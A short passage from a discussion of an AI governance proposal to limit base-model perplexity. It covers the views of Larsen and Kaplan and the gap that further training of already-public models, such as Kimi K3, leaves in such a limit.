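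Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party decides whether companies are complying. They think it would slow development somewhat and that companies could add limits on post-training later. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. Kaplan likewise treats loss as only one part of a complete system for pacing AI.

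A perplexity limit applies to companies that train new base models but has no effect on base models that are already public. Cognition built its SWE-2 coding model by training Kimi K3 further, and anyone with enough chips could do the same without lowering the base model's perplexity.
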